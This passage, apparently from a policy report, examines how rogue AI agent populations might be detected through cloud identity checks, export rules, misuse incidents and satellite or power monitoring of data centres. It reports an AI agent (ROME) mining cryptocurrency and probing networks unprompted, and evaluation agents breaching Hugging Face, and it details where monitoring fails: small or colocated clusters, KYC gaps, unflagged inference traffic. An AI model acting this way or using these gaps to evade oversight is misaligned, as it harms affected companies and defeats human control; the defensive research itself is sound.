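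American customers would have faced no verification unless they added a foreign owner or resold the service to a foreigner, which is an odd gap if the concern is rogue AI. A cloud company would have had to use the details customers supplied to decide which of them were foreign, and the department itself asked whether those details would be enough.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and it seems to have got no further. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, an entry in a technology regulation tracker, gives the rule's status as "processing consultation", dated the same day. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on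 AI training, but the identity checks rest on the 2021 order.

Since then, American policy has focused on the narrower worry that Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it already controls exports, and would leave the department to decide which items and countries to restrict. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), a July analysis by the law firm Freshfields, gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

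In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

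The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Renting that many would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a month. They could run about 1,050 agents at the older chips' rate given earlier, or about 17,000 at the rate of the newest racks.

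The rule doesn't mention rogue AI, but it may strengthen KYC checks abroad more than the 2024 proposal did. A supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether any of them is under Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A data centre that wants American chips therefore has good reason to find out who owns even its small customers, because it can't otherwise show that it is below the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may also need to know about their customers' customers, which many existing contracts don't allow for.

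Still, the checks a data centre has to make are meant to identify customers that are Chinese (or Russian, Iranian and so on). A rogue population has no headquarters or parent company. If it rented through a company with unremarkable owners, the data centre could carry out every check correctly and have nothing to report.

The rule may not last in its present form. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. The law firm notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law. Congress had not passed one as of 18 November.

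A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some chip exports to China only if the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

The EU has many rules for cloud companies, but none of those described here requires them to verify the identity of someone renting a GPU. Heim and colleagues mention duties concerning personal data, child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires companies that host data to accept reports of illegal content, but protects them from any general obligation to monitor what they store. The AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems.

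### Should identity checks be compulsory?

The first argument for compulsory identity checks is that they would help investigators find out who was behind an attack. If an AI on rented servers attacks a hospital, investigators can trace the address to a cloud company within hours, but they can't get any further if the company has only a false name and a dead email account. Heim and colleagues argue that good records would link computing to real people and organizations and help with investigations after an incident. Airlines already verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and banks keep records to prevent money laundering.

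Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. One of their examples of cutting off a customer is shutting down an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which is close to the threat considered here.

Identity checks may also be a bigger obstacle for an AI than for a human criminal. An AI has no passport and can't legally own a company, so if a seller requires a verified person, the AI has to rely on a human, willing or not, who gives investigators another lead. But a check at sign-up can't establish who is using the account six months later, and a person who passed it honestly might have since lost control of an agent.

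The strongest practical objection to the proposed requirements is that they would miss the people most worth catching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* called them a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors and warned of a false sense of security. ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undiscovered for a long time. ITIF also feared that paperwork would take staff away from finding actual abuse. The objection that capable actors would get through carries less weight for a small population of rogue AIs, at least at first, because a newly escaped AI might lack a state's resources.

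Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. To find a handful of bad customers, companies would have to collect identity details on everyone who rents a server and protect those details from thieves. The 2024 proposal left out national identification numbers because the department thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The department also asked whether companies should have to delete the data of purely American accounts.

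The cost is partly fixed, which is why it worries smaller sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an operations manager would need two weeks to design a programme and half a week to two weeks for each update. Companies with foreign resellers would spend about three more weeks teaching them the rules. That time would matter far more to a marketplace with five employees than to Amazon. The bureau's answer was to let US resellers adopt their supplier's programme. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, also complained that the standards were vague and that the definition of a provider ignored how little some companies know about their customers.

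Checking only the biggest customers would reduce all these burdens. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a threshold of computing power that would rise or fall over time, so that the scheme covered developers of frontier models and almost no one else. Heim and colleagues also focus on customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This makes sense for training, but the 16-chip rental would take between 18 and 29 years to cost $10 million, so a scheme on that scale would miss a small rogue population completely. Lowering the threshold enough to include one would bring back the privacy and cost problems.

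Customers can also avoid one country's checks by renting in another. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The November rule partly addresses this problem by applying to American chips abroad, though it deals only with ownership.

Some critics of the 2024 proposal preferred its alternative, which would exempt a company from the identity rules if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology saw particular promise in companies joining a consortium to do this, and thought cloud companies in allied countries might join voluntarily. If members shared information about suspicious accounts, they could notice possible signs of rogue AI that identity checks alone would not reveal, such as a customer closing an account at one company and opening another elsewhere the same day, or renting two servers from each of 50 companies.

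## How often, and how fast, have providers caught misused GPUs?

Nobody knows what share of GPU misuse cloud companies catch, because nobody knows how many cases they miss. Individual cases are better evidence of how quickly misuse is caught and what raises the alarm. In the recent cases described here, the misuse was revealed by network traffic, program code or signs of a break-in, never by the chips' power draw or utilisation. Twice, the people who got the first alert misread or underestimated it.

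### ROME

Research teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent for multi-step coding tasks. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what went wrong while they trained it by reinforcement learning on Alibaba's cloud servers.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network control or an outside intruder.

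That was a reasonable guess, since either is far more common than an agent that starts mining unprompted. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, without being instructed to. The agent had also used some of the GPU capacity meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

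The cloud company's firewall detected odd traffic from a training server, but it took the customer's logs to establish whether a person, malware or the model was responsible. With a rogue AI population, there might be no honest customer to ask for the logs.

The team notes that its first signal didn't come from the training curves, which show how well a model is learning. Utilisation readings might not have helped either, because training already keeps GPUs busy, and a chip that switches to mining may draw about as much power as before.

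The team's account of the incident gives no dates, number of GPUs or cost, so it's impossible to say how long the mining lasted. The team is also the only source for it. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from The Block (*Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, 2026) or Axios (*This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*). The paper came out in December 2025 but, according to The Block, drew wide attention only in March, after the head of another AI company posted the passage on X.

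The Block adds that the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team makes a weaker claim, that the mining and the other unauthorised actions were "instrumental side effects" of the training. It doesn't say where the proceeds would have gone or suggest that the agent was trying to keep itself running. ROME is evidence that an agent can divert GPUs without being told to, but a self-sustaining population of agents would have to do more than that.

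The misuse also didn't require a very large model. ROME has 30 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fill less than half the memory of a single H100.

### Miners in other people's cloud accounts

People have been mining cryptocurrency on stolen cloud computing for years. The thief keeps the coins, while the account holder or the cloud company pays for the chips. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, describes attackers who break into cloud systems to mine on a large scale and try to stay hidden because they earn more the longer they mine.

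*STRIKE* names two main ways to detect mining. One is to look for unusual processor or GPU activity, especially on machines that should be idle. This should work well for a company that has forgotten about a test server, but badly for one that runs its GPUs at full capacity, as ROME's developers presumably did. The other is to recognise known mining software and behaviour, which works even on a busy machine. The alert about ROME's mining came from this second method.

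The loss depends mostly on how quickly someone reacts. At the rental prices used earlier, a thief who starts 16 H100s on someone else's account runs up charges of $40 to $64 an hour. If an alert is sent on Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours, the bill reaches $2,400 to $3,840 by Monday morning. A victim with no alerts might not find out until the monthly invoice arrives.

### Forty-three mining apps

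In *Your Space is My Zone* (June 2026), Gu, Pu and colleagues looked for several kinds of abuse on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three platforms that host AI applications. Developers upload apps to these platforms, and other people use the apps through a web browser without needing their own GPU. The researchers collected 972,546 public apps between September 2024 and December 2025.

They found mining code in 43 of them, or about one in 22,600. Forty-two were on Hugging Face and one was on Replicate. The developer of the Replicate app presented it as a tool for enlarging images and set it to run on A100 GPUs. Replicate charges the user for computing, so anyone who tried the app there would have paid to mine coins for someone else.

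Many of the other apps may never have used a GPU. Fourteen of them mined Monero, the most common currency, which its designers made suitable for ordinary processors. The study also counts apps that contain mining code, so its count doesn't show how much any of them mined.

ModelScope had no miners, but it hosts too few apps to tell whether its rules are the reason. It requires developers to build on official software packages, while Hugging Face lets them bring almost anything. At Hugging Face's rate, you would expect 0.4 miners among ModelScope's roughly 8,000 apps and about one among Replicate's 25,000, so the counts are too low to show which platform is better at keeping miners out.

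Nor do they show how many miners the platforms had already removed. The 43 are the ones that were still there for outsiders to find. Gu and colleagues don't say how long those miners had been online, but they also found 27 apps with obvious backdoors (code that lets an outsider take control), some of which had been online for more than a year. Another user had copied one of these apps along with its backdoor, and both the original and the copy were public.

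The study also includes a rare measurement of false alarms, though for a different kind of problem. One of its tools looked for Hugging Face apps that wrote passwords and other secrets into their logs, and flagged 936. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94.

If the rest were similar, about 760 of the 936 flags were wrong. That is only 0.08 percent of the 938,602 Hugging Face apps in the study, but about four out of five flags, because real leaks were even rarer. Checking 936 public apps is tedious but possible. A cloud company with the same share of false alarms would have to investigate hundreds of customers whose work it isn't supposed to read.

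### Stolen access to AI models

A thief can use an AI without taking over any GPUs by stealing a customer's key. This is a long string of characters that the customer's software usually uses to identify itself to the model company. The company bills the customer's account for whatever anyone does with the key.

Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different keys and other credentials that developers had left in the code or software packages of 4,846 apps. Most weren't for AI models, though OpenAI keys were common. The largest groups were 662 private encryption keys, 145 keys for Alibaba's cloud and 125 for Hugging Face. Another 138 apps recorded sensitive credentials that users had typed in, including OpenAI keys.

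Hugging Face already scans apps for exposed secrets, but it missed these. Even an official Replicate app contained a key to the Replicate team's own Hugging Face account, and the same key then turned up in 76 other apps.

The study doesn't count how many of the exposed keys were stolen. If a thief uses one, the model company receives a request with a valid key from an account in good standing. The company may notice that the account is suddenly busier, or the account holder may notice the bill. A hobbyist would probably notice the 53 million tokens a month that a single agent could write, but a software company with thousands of users might not.

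This crime is probably closer than mining to what a rogue population would need, because the thief gets inference directly instead of coins that would have to be spent on it. But the account holder can cancel the key in a minute, which would stop every agent that depended on it.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach first?

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, even though OpenAI was running them on its own infrastructure.

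OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13, the last part of an attack that began on July 9. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably between Monday and Wednesday, two to four days after the compromise began. OpenAI made the connection after nine days.

OpenAI had also received several warnings before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except the day Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which is an estimate based on Hugging Face's announcement.

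| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | An outage sets off another alert. OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline |
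| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13–15 (estimate) | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
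| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach |

The staff who answered the June alert correctly traced it to agents in an evaluation but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the day after the July 19 alert, which was about something else. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. As with ROME, attribution came from comparing two sets of records, but these belonged to different companies.

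Hugging Face could have been faster too. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempted attacks over several days, but nobody reacted to the logged alerts. Kaspersky sells security products, so it has an interest in telling companies to watch their alerts more closely. But Hugging Face's own announcement also suggests that its response was slow. The intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

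OpenAI's GPU readings probably wouldn't have helped anyone much, because the company had started the evaluations itself and so expected the chips to be busy.

### The cases nobody caught

These cases are known only because somebody caught them, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that thieves hijack 100 cloud accounts, and the cloud company finds 40 within a day, finds 20 after a month and never finds the rest. The median detection time would be a day or less for the 60 recorded cases, but a month for all 100 accounts.

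Counts of publicly known cases also miss incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A count made in early July would have left those incidents out.

One way to estimate what a detector misses is to check a sample of the cases it didn't flag. Gu and colleagues read 100 apps chosen at random from 879 high-risk apps that their tools had passed, and found three with code that attackers could exploit and two that leaked secrets. They could do this because the apps were public. A cloud company would have to read customers' private work to run the same check on those it hadn't flagged.

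The record of human misuse is also mostly about cryptocurrency mining, whose traffic cloud companies already watch for. A miner has to keep sending that traffic because it earns nothing unless it reports its results to a cryptocurrency network or a group of miners. Inference doesn't have to send results to any particular place, so the text it produces can stay on the server or leave as ordinary web traffic.

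If ROME had used its spare GPU capacity to run a second language model, the firewall might still have flagged its attempts to reach other machines, but there would have been no mining traffic to flag. The team might eventually have noticed that training was slow, and would probably have looked for a bug first.

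## How large must a private cluster be before outsiders can find it?

Outsiders can usually find a cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if it has its own building, because removing 10 megawatts of heat takes equipment that is visible in satellite photographs. At a tenth of that size, the building could pass for a small hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one small test, and it doesn't apply to a cluster inside a larger data centre.

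Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME mining, but a private operator has no cloud company between it and the internet to detect such activity. Observers can instead look for the building or trace the chips from the factory. Researchers developed both methods to track large companies and governments that might break a treaty. Heat can also help observers find other operators' buildings, since a chip gives off the same heat whoever runs it.

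### Measuring a data centre from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the features its researchers look for in satellite photographs. Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators stand in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. There is normally a substation nearby, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. A factory may have one of these features, but the combination is distinctive.

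The researchers usually hear about a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post before searching photographs of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also use local permits. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application may give the number of generators, the address and the owner. The researchers have much less to start from when nobody has announced a cluster.

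Once they have found the building, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. Epoch has worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The calculation is then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch calculates a site's total power by multiplying its IT power, the electricity used by the computers, by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. This overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lights and power supplies.

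At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity in gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates aren't that good. Based on the specifications, a site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, although Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so if it estimates 10 megawatts, the true value is probably between 7 and 14. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

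Where possible, Epoch checks one source against another. It had six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Thermal images can show whether a data centre is running or only has its cooling equipment installed. SynMax, a company that monitors construction, flew a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt building with all its cooling installed and found the roof uniformly cold, so the data centre hadn't started up. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that it says shows activity inside a large Texas data centre in near real time.

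That data centre belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and a thermal camera can't show whether heat comes from mining or AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They add that ordinary photographs may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, although their cooling may help identify them.

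### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map?

Epoch AI's public map of data centres covered 13 sites in the United States when it launched, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide, so the map covered about 15 percent of the total.

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates the share at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. In late November it listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 megawatts each.

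The other 55 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch starts with the biggest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and still covers the United States better than other countries. But Epoch also says that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. A government that searched systematically might find a good deal more than the 45 percent Epoch has listed so far.

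### Is one kilowatt per chip about right?

The earlier estimates used about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists a site in Virginia with 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 megawatts of IT power, or 0.93 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table adds two sites from the main map and two from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* and *Google Omaha*.

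| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Marble, North Carolina | 43,000 | 36 MW | 0.84 kW |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW |
| CoreWeave, Chester, Virginia | 88,000 | 82 MW | 0.93 kW |
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 kW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 kW |

The check is partly circular, because Epoch often calculates a site's computing capacity from its power and chip specifications. IT power also leaves out cooling. If the Chester site's total power is 1.4 times its IT power, it draws about 115 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

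Actual H100s may need more than 1 kilowatt each. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 of them draw about 150 megawatts, of which the GPUs use 70 and other parts of the servers and the network use most of the rest. So a site that draws 10 megawatts in total probably holds between 7,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 1-kilowatt rule is good enough here because nobody knows the detection threshold precisely.

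### Why 10 megawatts stands out

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined clusters of different sizes to see how small one could get before each detection method failed. They were concerned with states that break a treaty on AI.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as many of the sites Epoch already measures. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing such a cluster would be difficult but don't rule it out.

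A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. It has to shed 10 megawatts of heat, equivalent to five 1-kilowatt space heaters on every square metre of floor. Operators normally do this with large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An analyst who sees a long row of towers next to a small building therefore has good reason to look closer.

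Manufacturers' standard designs for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same ones. Central chillers of all kinds serve 19 percent of US commercial floorspace.

A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only a few outdoor air-conditioning units. About 43 percent of US commercial buildings have units of this kind. A drone could photograph them from much closer than a satellite, but the sharper image would not show that they were cooling a cluster.

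The evidence that satellites can find 10-megawatt sites comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find a third of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in five. The largest site missed in the test had 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real threshold could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research.

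They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged even one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms.

There are exceptions above 10 megawatts too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch recognises these buildings because Amazon has built so many, but a single building of an unfamiliar design would be harder to spot. Epoch expects designs without visible fans to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

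### What the electricity company would notice

A data centre uses electricity day and night, while most shops and offices use much less after closing time. An electricity company could search its records for customers with high, steady consumption, whatever their roofs look like. But the search would also find customers running things other than AI all night.

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparisons. They take the counts of data centres from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

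| Cluster | Steady draw | Data centres at least this large worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Between 335 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
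| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States |

Pilz and Heim didn't estimate the number of data centres above 1 megawatt, so the middle row only combines the outer limits of their other two estimates. Their 10-megawatt estimate is 335 to 1,325, and Koopmanschap and Barten start the middle row's range at 1,325 instead of 335. The 10-megawatt count is probably too low because it misses some companies' own data centres and many in China.

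If an inspector can visit one site a day, 250 days a year, five inspectors could visit 1,325 data centres in just over a year. Visiting a million businesses that each draw around 100 kilowatts would take 4,000 inspectors about a year, and at nearly all of those sites they would find only ordinary equipment such as refrigerators.

Some of the larger electricity customers, such as paper mills, are easy to rule out by sight. Cryptocurrency mines are harder because, like AI clusters, they are buildings full of hot computers that run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the US, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

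Electricity records work best in combination with satellite photographs. A warehouse that has no unusual cooling equipment visible but uses as much power as a large hospital is worth inspecting, though neither the satellite analyst nor the electricity company could tell that alone. The company has to agree to share its records, and a foreign government looking for a hidden cluster can't count on that. The company also can't meter power that a site generates for itself, but in the United States a site that runs its own gas turbines normally needs an air quality permit, and the turbines are visible from above.

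### A cluster inside someone else's data centre

Many data centres are colocation buildings, in which a landlord provides the power, cooling and security and several tenants install their own computers. A tenant's cluster adds no new building and may not add cooling units or a substation. An analyst looking at the roof sees the equipment for all the tenants together.

If Epoch's estimate is within its usual factor of 1.4, it could put a building with 50 megawatts of IT power anywhere from 36 to 70 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster could be added or removed without noticeably changing the estimate, and a 1-megawatt cluster would be only 2 percent of the total. The 10-megawatt threshold therefore applies only to clusters in their own buildings.

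Even the largest AI companies use space of this kind. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch describes Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as a mixture of weatherproof tents, colocation buildings and Meta's own data centres. Epoch says that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes can't tell who uses the computers or what share each one uses.

The landlord knows more, because it has the lease and each tenant's power readings. A 10-megawatt tenant in a 50-megawatt building would be one of its most important customers, and someone on the staff would surely know what the company claimed to do. But the two servers that can run a trillion-parameter model draw only 16 kilowatts, so the landlord would have little reason to ask about them. It would then be in much the same position as the cloud company whose customer pays on time, except that the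 landlord doesn't own the chips and may not know how many there are.

An inspector with a right of entry could count the chips in a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear plants against their designs. Similar checks at data centres would help ensure that no hidden rooms held undeclared chips. Nobody today has a right of entry to AI clusters in general, and a landlord would need a reason to invite inspectors in.

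### Under the sea and under the ground

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Data centres have already operated underwater. Microsoft kept a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial underwater data centres. But Microsoft's cylinder drew only 240 kilowatts, while the cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 capsules if each used 2 megawatts.

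Waste heat released into the sea is hard for thermal satellites to detect because the water carries it away. In calm, fresh water, such as a lake, 150 megawatts of waste heat would, by one calculation, warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes, and analysts might notice that. On most open coasts, currents would keep surface warming below natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

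Sound works slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the local electricity supply. The researchers estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away, although a foreign state would usually have to place it inside territorial waters. Wind farms, ships' generators and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone who heard the hum would still need a sonar survey to identify its source.

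The best time to detect an underwater cluster is before it starts running. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions. Satellites can also monitor the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels.

Repairs would give outsiders a second chance to find a training cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug and clean network parts by hand, so a seabed cluster would need either regular visits from ships or many spare parts. Inference on small groups of chips depends less on one large network, so repair ships might not reveal a cluster used that way.

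Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater clusters are unlikely, and that only a wealthy state willing to waste a lot of money could build one of this size. They consider underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings more plausible because technicians can walk in. A rogue AI population that could hire a cable ship and a submarine yard would already have left many other traces.

Building a cluster underground hides the chips, but the site must still release heat, and lorries must come and go during construction. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can already detect underground construction. Sensors can also pick up vibrations from underground cooling machinery, but someone must first place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

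### More computing from the same heat

A 10-megawatt cluster will be as easy to see in three years as it is now, but it will probably have much more computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers had grown 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a 10-megawatt cluster would hold about 24,000 H100-equivalents in three years, compared with 10,000 today.

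Computing per megawatt could rise faster. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to go from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026 to 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. That would be a 2.7-fold rise in computing per megawatt in two years, or about 1.65-fold a year. This projection covers a single site that still has some older chips to improve on, so it may overstate the trend.

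If computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, 10 megawatts would power about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1). At the rates given earlier for older chips and new racks, that is enough for 57,000 to 940,000 agents, compared with 14,000 to 230,000 today.

By the same arithmetic, an analyst would have to find a smaller building. After three years, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.2 megawatts at the slower rate and 2.4 megawatts at the faster one. Clymer's program has already missed a site larger than 2.4 megawatts.

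Only an operator with new chips gets this benefit. Someone who bought a warehouse of second-hand H100s would need as much electricity and cooling as someone who bought the same number in 2024.

### Counting the chips instead

An AI cluster can look like a supermarket, and millions of buildings could hold a small one, so some researchers would rather track the chips. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a known data centre.

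In principle this works as well for 16 chips as for 100,000, because serial numbers, unlike heat and cooling, don't become harder to notice as a cluster shrinks. But a smaller shipment is easier to steal in transit.

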